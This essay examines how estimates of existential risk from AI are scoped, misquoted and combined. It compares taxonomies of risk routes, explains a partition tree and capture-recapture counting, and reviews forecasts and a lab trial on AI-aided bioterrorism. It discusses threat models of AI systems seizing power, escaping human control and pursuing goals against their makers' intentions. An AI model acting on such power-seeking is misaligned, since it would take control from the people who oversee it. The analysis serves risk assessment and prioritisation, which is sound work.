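Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Carlsmith's number in the same thread. He pointed out that a 5% estimate means being about 95% confident "there won't be such a disaster" by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. The word "such" keeps this accurate, because without it the sentence would mean that Carlsmith was about 95% confident that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe by any route, which he never claimed.

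Bensinger also gave an example of when 95% confidence is reasonable. If an urn contains balls of seventeen colours, nobody should expect the next one to be magenta. With equal numbers of each colour, the chance of magenta is about 6%. But if magenta stands for an AI takeover and four other colours stand for other kinds of catastrophe, the chance of drawing one of the five is about 29%, even though 94% confidence of not drawing magenta is still correct.

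Christiano defended low numbers on different grounds. He argued that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is a specific event, because most things as specific as humans building an AI that outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers them "just don't happen". People take the scenario seriously only because of a particular argument, so its probability depends on whether that argument is right. This is a good reason to start with a low probability for any one route, but a much weaker reason for a low total, because "AI ruins the future somehow" is far less specific and could come true in many different ways.

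### A lower bound taken as a best guess

Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because it leaves out cases in which one of his premises is false. In the report he added only a percentage point or two for such cases. Replying to Bensinger, he said he didn't think the ones he had in mind made up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking systems. If they made up half, the total risk from such systems would be 10%.

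Bensinger thought that publishing minimums had misled people before. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI "at least 10%" within twenty years with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness. Bensinger accepted that a minimum is easier to defend and may be all an author needs to justify a decision. But readers never learn the author's real estimate, and they anchor on the lowest number in the range. A month later, Carey made roughly the mistake Bensinger had predicted when he turned Karnofsky's minimums into part of a 3% consensus.

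### Using the number to set priorities

A misquoted estimate can do more damage when someone uses it to divide money or effort. Suppose a foundation wants to split a budget between AI and engineered pandemics in proportion to the danger. Using Carlsmith's 5% for AI and Ord's 1 in 30, or 3.3%, for pandemics, it gives AI 60% of the money. But Ord's figure covers every engineered pandemic over a century, including those made with AI's help, while Carlsmith's covers one AI route over about fifty years. If the foundation put the total risk from AI by any route over the same century at 10%, AI's share would be 75%, less an adjustment for pandemics counted in both figures.

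In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe caused by machine intelligence" in the next hundred years at between 1% and 10%. It publishes its research for people choosing careers, so the figure was directly relevant to what they decided to work on. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% to a narrower event, in which humanity fails to solve technical safety problems and permanently loses much of its future's value.

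The narrower event is part of the wider one, so those researchers and 80,000 Hours could not both have been right unless most of the danger lay more than a century away. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that so many of his colleagues held that view and offered to bet on it. Bensinger could show the conflict because he had spelled out both events. Without those definitions, "over 10%" beside "1–10%" would have looked like an ordinary difference of opinion.

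### The request for an overall figure

On 2 June 2021 Wei Dai, the computer scientist and writer on AI risk whose warning about narrow definitions was mentioned earlier, asked Carlsmith in the comments for his estimates of existential risk from AI overall and from all causes. If the AI figure was much higher than 5%, Dai wanted to know what else it included. He thought anyone who discusses one type of existential risk should also give these wider figures, because people need them to choose between risks.

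His remaining reason was that some people are more optimistic than others about everything, which makes their absolute estimates hard to compare but affects the ratios between one person's estimates less. An optimist might put the risk from power-seeking AI at 1% and the risk from AI by any route at 2%, while a pessimist puts them at 20% and 40%. Their estimates differ twentyfold, but both attribute half of the risk to power-seeking, and a funder choosing between kinds of AI work could use that.

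Carlsmith did not reply to him in the thread. Carlsmith's closest answer came a month earlier, in an exchange with Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge. Belfield had noticed that ten of the eleven ways Carlsmith listed for an AI system to gain power seemed equally available to a small group of people in control of advanced AI. He asked whether it mattered much if the AI or the group took over. Carlsmith said he was "definitely concerned about misuse scenarios too", but that how to weigh misuse against misalignment was a big question he would mostly leave for another time.

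### Does the omission matter?

Quoting a single-route estimate as a total makes little difference if the other routes are improbable. Lifland's estimate rose only from 30% for Carlsmith's route to 35–40% for all routes, so quoting the 30% as a total would not have been far off. For Christiano the difference was much larger. Belfield's observation makes it hard to assume without argument that the other routes add little. Someone who believes an AI system could use those ten mechanisms can't dismiss takeover by people because nobody could gain that much power. They would need another reason, for example that rival governments would find it easier to stop a human group, and a chain of premises about misaligned AI doesn't include such a reason.

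The omission also matters little to someone who is only deciding whether to fund alignment research. Suppose misalignment has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and other routes have an independent 20% chance. Solving alignment completely would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 76% to 80%, a gain of four percentage points instead of the five suggested by the 5% estimate alone. If the other routes came to 50%, however, the gain would be only 2.5 points, half of what that estimate suggests. Choosing between alignment projects can be harder, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants would also be useful to a would-be dictator.

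#### The included route may be too high

Thorstad objects that people overestimate the power-seeking route itself. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, he accepted that almost any agent, including a toddler or a toad, would be better placed to achieve its goals if it had more power. But it doesn't follow that the agent is disposed to try to disempower humanity. Researchers have also supported the worry with mathematical results that aim to show that agents with a wide variety of goals would tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argued that the leading theorems face five challenges.

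The evidence doesn't settle the matter for either side. Hadshar judged the case for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". Bales and colleagues noted that what matters is which goals future systems will actually have. Human intentions and training will constrain those goals, so we may learn little about the systems companies build by proving or refuting a claim about most possible goals.

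If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's 5% could be higher than the true total even though it leaves routes out. That is a reason to distrust 5% as a lower bound, but it doesn't make the omitted routes less important. If they come to 1%, adding them raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to about 6%, which is no more than his own estimate varies. It raises Thorstad's from 0.00002% to about 1%, a fifty-thousandfold increase. Quoting a single-route estimate as a total therefore understates the risk by a much larger factor for a sceptic about misalignment than for Carlsmith.

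This assumes that the sceptic's doubts are specific to misalignment, and Thorstad's may not be. He assigned only a 0.5% probability to the premise that AI power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone. If his reason is that humanity is very hard to subdue permanently, he should presumably think a human dictator is unlikely to succeed either.

#### The numbers may be too unreliable to use

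Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, as an insurer counts house fires, and no tested theory from which to calculate the chance, as physicists calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers. Hinton seems to agree, although his own figure appears in most of the lists. According to Axios, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

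Critics who call these estimates worthless have a strong case against a government that would put 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as though somebody had measured it. Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for much the same event that differed more than a millionfold, and nobody would accept an instrument with that spread for setting a building code. But if the estimates are worthless, a low one shouldn't reassure anyone. Whatever the values are, the total probability can't be lower than the probability of any one route. Even without probabilities, a list of routes shows a minister that rules about misaligned systems won't necessarily stop a terrorist.

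Governments also have to decide what to do before reliable figures exist. As Carlsmith put it, our actions will often express "bets" about the future even without an explicit forecast. A government that ignores AI risk is betting that the risk is small or that it can do nothing useful about it. Writing down a rough probability at least lets other people see the bet and argue with it.

### Reading a total as the misalignment risk

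People also make the opposite mistake and read a total as an estimate for one route. Carlsmith came close to it when he listed public estimates he found relevant to his own 5% for misaligned power-seeking, including a median of 5% from a 2017 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked about extremely bad long-run outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, whatever the cause, and set no date. A respondent who gave 5% to all such outcomes combined could give at most 5% to misaligned power-seeking, and less if they worried about anything else. The typical researcher may therefore have been less worried about Carlsmith's route than he was, even though the two figures match.

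The mistake would be more serious with Christiano's 46%. A funder who read that figure as the probability of AI takeover might spend everything on alignment and nothing on the other routes, which make up more than half of the 46%.

### Wording an estimate so that its scope survives

Readers dropped Carlsmith's "of this kind" because the phrase meant nothing outside his abstract. An estimate is harder to misquote if the route is the subject of the sentence, because anyone quoting the number then has to include the route or visibly reword the sentence. The same sentence should also give the event, the date and the author's total, if there is one. Lifland could have written that AI has a 35–40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, including a 30% chance of doing so by seizing power against its makers' intentions. Someone who quoted only the part before the comma would still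 report his view accurately.

Carlsmith had published no total in 2021. With his extra point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside the six premises, he could have written:

> "My best guess is that there is a 6–7% chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seize power against their makers' intentions and cause an existential catastrophe, and I have not estimated how much other routes to AI catastrophe would add."

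## Listing the routes without gaps or double counting

To publish a total in 2021, Carlsmith would have had to decide which other routes to estimate. Omitting a route would have made the total too low, and counting the same catastrophe under two routes would have made it too high.

There are two ways to list the routes. An insurer estimating the probability that a warehouse will burn down could write down the causes she knows of, such as faulty wiring, a dropped cigarette and an overheating forklift battery. This is an open list, and she may later find that she forgot lightning. Or she could ask whether someone started the fire deliberately and, if not, whether it began inside the building. Every possible fire then falls under exactly one of three headings: arson, accidental fires that begin inside, and accidental fires that begin outside. Such a set of headings is a partition. It covers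 lightning even if she never thinks of it, though the headings may not help her think of it. She could also turn her open list into a partition by adding "anything else", but the probability of that catch-all is hard to estimate.

### The main classifications

Policy analysts used to divide the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objects that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Its example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore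 wanted analysts to add a structural perspective, which examines how technology and incentives shape each other.

Adding up separate probabilities for accident, misuse and structure would count some events twice. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. The post does identify some cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as careful companies handing control to AI systems because they would otherwise go out of business. An estimator who wants a separate figure for structural risk should limit it to cases like these.

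Negligence is another problem for the older division. A commenter on the same post noted that lawyers distinguish five degrees of responsibility: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter understood the post to mean that negligent but unintended disasters might account for most of the existential risk, and placed them between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that "accident" can include blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Either usage is workable, but negligence goes uncounted if the accident and misuse estimates both exclude it.

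Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures, and rogue AI systems that escape human control. These four also overlap. Under malicious use they discuss people who deliberately release dangerous agents, such as ChaosGPT, an open-source agent whose instructions included "destroy humanity". Under rogue AI they discuss people who build power-seeking systems with malicious intent, which is nearly the same thing. In another of their examples, a race leads a company to skimp on security, one of its systems leaks, and somebody uses it to do harm. That catastrophe fits three of the four headings. The overlap matters little for their purpose of identifying problems worth working on, but it would inflate a sum of the four probabilities.

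Critch and Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, set out to cover every case. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, borrow the logic of the fault tree, a diagram in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes until the end points cover every possibility. Their tree sorts harms to society by what the creators of the AI technology did and expected:

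1. No single group was mainly responsible for creating it (diffusion of responsibility).
2. One group created it and expected no major impact (bigger than expected).
3. The group expected a major impact but no substantial risk (worse than expected).
4. The group foresaw the risk but did not intend harm (wilful indifference).
5. The group intended harm and was not acting for a state (criminal weaponisation).
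6. The group intended harm and was acting for a state (state weaponisation).

This tree is useful for identifying harms that no single actor causes. Critch and Russell's examples of diffusion of responsibility include the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over $1 trillion off the American stock market. Critch and Russell also imagine a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade with one another until they exhaust the farmland and drinking water that people need.

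But misaligned power-seeking has no branch of its own. A system that seizes power might come from no identifiable group, from a laboratory that expected it to have little impact, or from a company that knew the danger and went ahead. Anyone adding Carlsmith's 5% to estimates for the six types would first have to divide it among at least four of them. Repurposed technology is also hard to place. The tree includes an unexpected new use of a research prototype as an example of "bigger than expected", but the discussion of criminal weaponisation includes delivery-drone software adapted to carry explosives.

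A partition can also be complete but cover the wrong event. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides events in which AI helps to kill nearly everyone into unintentional killing and intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Every such event fits at least one of these five headings, and the paper assigns it to the first that fits. The paper explicitly excludes extinction through falling birth rates because nobody is killed. A permanent dictatorship with billions of living subjects falls outside the taxonomy for the same reason. Adding up perfect estimates for all five headings would therefore miss both kinds of existential catastrophe.

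The largest open list of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that is still being updated. The March 2026 version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24, and just 7% of frameworks include risks from interactions among many AI systems. The risks can't be added up as they stand, because the repository's domains overlap and it doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. It also includes risks far short of existential catastrophe, such as plagiarism and biased hiring.

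Many recent overviews group AI risks under three broad headings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and lists race dynamics, accidents and indifference separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction and has no separate heading for people using AI to seize power.

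The table shows where each route would go under five of these schemes.

| Route | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Accident | Rogue AI | Spread over types 1–4 | AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment |
| Accident with no bid for power | Accident | Organisational risks | Mostly types 2 and 3 | Lack of capability or robustness | Accidents, listed separately |
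| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Types 5 and 6, sometimes 2 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse |
| AI-enabled human takeover | Misuse, though not discussed | Malicious use | Mostly types 5 and 6 | Power centralisation | Systemic |
| Structural risk | Structure | AI race | Type 1, or 6 if it leads to war | Competitive dynamics | Race dynamics, listed separately |
| Gradual disempowerment | Structure, in part | AI race | Type 1 | Loss of human agency | Systemic |
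| Multi-agent failure | No heading | Partly rogue AI | Type 1 | Multi-agent risks | No heading |
| Interaction routes | No heading | Discussed, but no heading | No heading | Not recorded | No heading |

Sources differ most in where they classify human takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts concentration of power under systemic risks. If a malicious-use estimate follows Hendrycks and colleagues and a systemic-risk estimate follows *The AI Risk Spectrum*, adding them would count human takeover twice. Adding a misuse estimate that follows *The AI Risk Spectrum* to an AI-race estimate that follows Hendrycks and colleagues would leave it out.

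Accidents that don't involve an AI system seeking power need their own row. Carlsmith's chain excludes them, and they don't fit the definitions of misuse, structural risk or the other omitted routes. For example, an AI system could do immense damage by running a power grid badly or misreading a radar signal as a missile attack.

### The AI Safety Camp map

Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents a partition that a team built at AI Safety Camp 2026, a programme in which small groups carry out research projects. It is an online tree in which users enter their own probabilities. They choose the catastrophe and the time horizon, and the tree then divides possible worlds with four questions:

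1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
3. If it comes from one, does that system have an internal model of the danger, so that it can represent the catastrophe and its own part in it?
4. If it does, does it expect to bring the catastrophe about?

These questions produce five kinds of world. For each, the user estimates how likely we are to be in that kind of world and how likely the catastrophe would be if we were. The tree multiplies each pair of numbers and adds the results. Here is how that works with invented figures:

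| Kind of world | Probability of this world | Probability of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make catastrophe more likely | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Danger from several AI systems | 44% | 10% | 4.4% |
| One system, no internal model | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| One system, has a model, doesn't expect catastrophe | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| One system, expects catastrophe | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
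| All worlds | 100% | | 12.8% |

The tool also shows which disagreements affect the total most. If this user raised their estimate of the danger in worlds with several AI systems from 10% to 15%, the total would rise by 2.2 points to 15.0%.

#### What the makers learned

The team reports that building the tree changed some members' views. They had not thought much about powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems causing a catastrophe by mistake, and now consider this significantly more likely than before. While trying to divide up the possible worlds, they noticed they had been assuming that any dangerous AI system must want the disaster. Herrington compares people who find such mistakes implausible to a chimpanzee who thinks that animals clever enough to reach the Moon would never be foolish enough to cause climate change.

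This is good evidence that a partition can help people find missing routes, because the question about what the system expects has a "no" branch and someone has to think of a case to put there. It is much weaker evidence that aligned systems are likely to make such mistakes, since the team gives an intuition and an analogy but no data.

#### What the tree hides

The tree has no separate branch for misuse. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a lethal virus, the danger comes mostly from one AI system, so the case belongs in one of the three single-system rows, depending on whether the chatbot can represent the consequences and expects them. But someone filling in the row for a system that "expects catastrophe" is likely to picture a rogue superintelligence, estimate the probability of that, and overlook the terrorist.

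The row for several AI systems is even vaguer. It includes AI systems that fight one another, systems that conspire against humanity, and nations that panic about each other's AI. It would also include gradual disempowerment if thousands of companies' systems slowly displaced people. In the invented example, this row contributes 4.4 of the 12.8 points, all from one judgement about these very different scenarios. A user who thought only of warring AI systems might enter 10% when separate estimates for each scenario would have come to 20%. Naming a mechanism seems to have raised the answers in the AI Impacts survey in a similar way.

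The first question is also a problem for anyone who wants the total risk from AI, because it asks whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely overall, not whether AI causes it. Suppose medical AI cuts the risk of extinction by a natural pandemic from 5% to 1%, while AI systems add a 3% risk of takeover. The overall risk falls from 5% to about 4%, so the user should answer "no", and the takeover ends up in the branch for worlds that AI hasn't made more dangerous. A natural pandemic can likewise end up in a branch that looks as if it contains only AI catastrophes. Herrington admits that the team found this distinction hard to define and argued about it repeatedly.

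An estimator can check whether a branch is too vague by writing down two or three stories that belong in it and asking whether the same evidence bears on all of them. Evidence about whether AI systems collude wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of a nuclear crisis between governments, so those stories need separate branches. Critch and Russell make a related point with the deliberately silly example of sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every case but be useless.

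#### Objections to the tree

Several commenters thought the tree asked the wrong questions. One said it was basically irrelevant whether a superintelligent system had a model of existential catastrophe, and suspected that the team had added the question in response to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic of existential risk. A team member replied that the question came from noticing that "AI" includes old-fashioned programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that a missile-detection system that doesn't understand what it is doing is a different sort of danger. The question is useful for separating these kinds of system, because engineers can test a missile-detection system in ways that would not work on a system that knew about the test. It is much less useful for estimating the risk from superintelligence, since nearly everyone would expect a superintelligent system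 to have a model of existential catastrophe.

Others wanted to include questions about how fast AI will improve, how hard alignment is, and whether governments will agree to a ban. These strongly affect the probabilities, but they are not routes to catastrophe. A ban could reduce the risk from terrorists, dictators and rogue systems, so it belongs in the estimate for each branch or among the stated conditions. Making it a branch would double the size of the tree without adding a new route.

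One commenter thought that misaligned superintelligence was much more likely than catastrophe from specialised AI and should have its own category. The team member replied that a structure for everyone will contain parts that seem meaningless to some people and essential to others. That is a reasonable defence of a tool for comparing opinions, but a person making one estimate doesn't need to suit everyone and should use the divisions that make their own evidence easiest to apply.

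### Boundary cases

Even a careful list needs rules for cases that fit under two headings. For example, someone might release an AI agent to cause havoc, and the agent might escape their control and take over the world. A misuse specialist may count this case because the person intended harm, and a misalignment specialist may count it because the agent ended up pursuing its own ends.

Suppose each specialist assigns 3% to the rest of their own subject and 1% to this case. If both include the case, the sum is 8%. If each leaves it to the other, the sum is 6%. The correct total is 7%, so both sums are wrong even though neither specialist has misjudged the danger.

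An estimator can sort catastrophes into routes by their immediate cause or by a necessary condition, something the catastrophe could not have happened without. These are the two tests from the earlier example of a virus designed with AI's help. A third option is to sort by remedy, the kind of measure that would have been the best way to prevent the catastrophe.

| Case | By proximate cause | By necessary condition | By remedy |
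|---|---|---|---|
| An agent released to cause havoc escapes and seizes power | Misaligned power-seeking | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse, if restricting access would have been easiest |
| Terrorists use a chatbot to design a pandemic virus | Pandemic, so perhaps not AI | Misuse, if they would have failed without it | Misuse or general biosecurity |
| A company skips tests to beat a rival, and its system seizes power | Misaligned power-seeking | Misalignment and structural risk | Structural risk, if regulation would have worked |
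| AI makes missiles easier to find, and a frightened state launches first | Nuclear war, so perhaps not AI | Structural risk | Arms control |

Classifying by proximate cause usually gives a single answer, but it can remove a catastrophe from the AI total. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Classifying by remedy is most useful to a funder, but it makes the categories unstable. If a cheap way to screen orders for synthetic DNA became available, the virus case might move from AI misuse to biosecurity even though it was still the same kind of danger.

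For estimating a total, necessary condition is the best of the three, because it counts every catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. But it often puts one catastrophe under two headings. An estimator can either give these interaction routes a heading of their own or rank the headings in advance and use the first that applies. Critch and Tsimerman use such a ranking. They also borrow a legal rule called transferred intent, so that if someone means to kill a few people and ends up killing nearly everyone, the whole disaster counts as intentional.

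The ranking affects what each figure means. If misuse comes first, the escaped agent counts as misuse. But Carlsmith's chain would also count it if all his premises held, because none of them depends on why somebody deployed the system. Anyone using his 5% would have to subtract such cases before adding an estimate for misuse. The estimators should write down their rule before anyone gives a number and apply it to every route.

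### Estimating how many routes are missing

Software companies have a similar problem when they want to know how many bugs an inspection missed. One method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

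In software, two inspectors read the same code separately and compare the bugs they find. The same arithmetic works for routes to catastrophe. Suppose one person lists 12 routes and another lists 10, with 8 in common. The first person found 8 of the second person's 10, or 80%. If that is also the share of all routes the first person found, then 12 is 80% of the total, which must be 15. In general, the estimated total is the product of the lengths of the two lists divided by the overlap:

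$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

Together the two people have named 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different routes, so the method suggests that one is missing.

This works only if the two lists are independent. Suppose the second person had thought of just four routes, two of which were on the first list, and then copied six others from it. The overlap is still 8, but only the four routes the second person thought of can be used to estimate how complete the first list is. The first person found half of them, so the estimated total is 12 × 4 ÷ 2 = 24, and ten routes are missing from both lists instead of one.

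Published lists of AI risks borrow from one another. Hendrycks and colleagues say their section on power-seeking draws heavily on Carlsmith's report. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes the production web among its scenarios. Critch also co-wrote two of the classifications. Even people who have never read each other's work may have seen the same films, and so remember the robot uprising and forget the same quieter dangers. Borrowing and shared influences both increase the overlap between lists, so the estimated number of missing routes is likely to be too low.

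The result also depends on what counts as the same route. If a stricter reader found only 6 matches between the lists of 12 and 10, the estimated total would be 20, with 16 routes named and four missing. The method doesn't estimate how probable each route is, so a single missing one could be more dangerous than the 14 in the original count.

For the same reasons, the repository's 24 subdomains are weaker evidence of a complete list than they seem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) described an earlier version with 65 frameworks, over 1,600 risks and the same number of subdomains. Adding nine more frameworks produced no new subdomain, which might mean that the list is nearly complete. But the new frameworks may have copied the old ones, and people sorting risks into existing categories tend to find one that fits. Only two of the 74 frameworks mention the welfare of AI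 systems, so there may well be other topics that all 74 missed.

Low overlap is therefore more informative than high overlap. If one person lists 12 routes, another lists 10, and only 3 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40, and their combined list of 19 is almost certainly far from complete. To make the check more useful, an organisation could ask people from different fields, such as a historian of dictatorships, a virologist and a machine-learning engineer, to write their lists before reading anyone else's.

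## Estimating deliberate misuse and seizure of power by people

Deliberate pandemics and coups are both routes to catastrophe in which people choose the harm and AI helps them cause it. They need separate estimates because a terrorist who wants mass death has to overcome biological obstacles and public health measures, while a would-be dictator has to overcome armies, courts and rival governments, and needs most people to stay alive.

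### Misuse as a chain

An estimator can break misuse into five questions:

1. How many people or groups want to cause mass death?
2. How many of them make a serious attempt?
3. How likely is an attempt to succeed, and how much does AI raise that chance?
4. How far does the harm spread?
5. Does harm on that scale end in an existential catastrophe, or does humanity recover?

The first two questions ask for a number of attempts, so this chain produces an expected number of catastrophes. When that number is far below one, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one catastrophe. The part that would not have happened without AI is

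$$(A_1 s_1 - A_0 s_0) \times w \times e$$

where $A_1$ and $A_0$ are the numbers of serious attempts with and without AI, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the chances that an attempt succeeds, $w$ is the share of successes that become worldwide disasters, and $e$ is the share of those disasters that are existential.

In an example with invented numbers, twenty groups make a serious attempt each decade, and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If a tenth of successes become worldwide disasters and a hundredth of those are existential, AI adds 0.04 percentage points to existential risk per decade. But AI may also lead people who would otherwise have given up to make an attempt. If it doubles the number of attempts to 40, the total increase is 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who studied only how much a chatbot helps people who are already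 trying would miss more than half of this increase.

History is the main evidence on the first two questions. Most terrorists want publicity, territory or concessions, which they couldn't get by killing everyone. But some groups do want mass death. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, had both money and trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks failed, but in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. The sect seems to have lacked skill more than will, which is why researchers worry about AI that can supply skill.

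### Forecasts of AI-aided epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of a biological attack. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

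The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. If AI had instead enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

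The 1.5% forecast is conditional on AI reaching that level on the virology test, which most participants expected to happen after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

Subtracting the 0.3% from the 1.5% gives a rough estimate of AI's contribution, 1.2 percentage points a year. It is rough because the experts' 0.3% may already include a little AI assistance. "Human-caused" also does not mean deliberate. When the institute asked a similar question in a later survey, it counted accidental releases as well as intentional ones, so some of the risk belongs under accidents.

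*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk only from attackers acting alone, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could produce worrying attack plans and also raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Another summary of the paper gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both versions imply that AI would make such epidemics six or seven times as likely.

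In the first version, the increase is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The second version's figures imply about 2 million. Either epidemic would be a terrible disaster but would kill fewer than one person in a thousand worldwide.

### What the novice trial found

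Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an experiment on the third question. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human help on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

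The main test was whether participants could complete the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI making success about four times less likely to making it 2.6 times more likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

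Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers could test this.

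The AI group had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists. Experts had associated that capability with a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, but there was no detectable rise in the number of novices who finished the core tasks. This result is a good reason not to replace the 0.3% with 1.5% just because a model passed the test, but a weaker reason to dismiss the 1.5% altogether, since the danger may come from people with some training, who would recognize a bad answer.

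The trial also differed from the real world in ways that could bias its result in either direction. The researchers supplied a stocked laboratory, which a terrorist would have to acquire. But they imposed a time limit and barred participants from asking anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

#### How the forecasters reacted

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%.

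Three months later, the researchers told them the results and asked again about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They evidently think novices' lack of skill is only one of the things preventing an attack. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. That fivefold advantage raised their median outbreak forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Even with a big improvement at the third step of the chain, an attacker still needs the motive, the materials and the secrecy. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter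 gave 1% or more.

#### Newer models

Neither study measured the effect of 2026 models. The trial's newest model came out in August 2025, and the epidemic forecasts are for 2028, under assumptions the institute wrote before April 2025. In the trial, models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences for participants, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised tools make far fewer such mistakes. The forecasters in the second survey expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

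The forecasters' record gives little guidance on how to correct those figures, because their errors went in opposite directions. Those in the 2025 study thought AI would take years longer to match the virologists than it did, while those in the later survey overestimated how much AI would help in a real laboratory.

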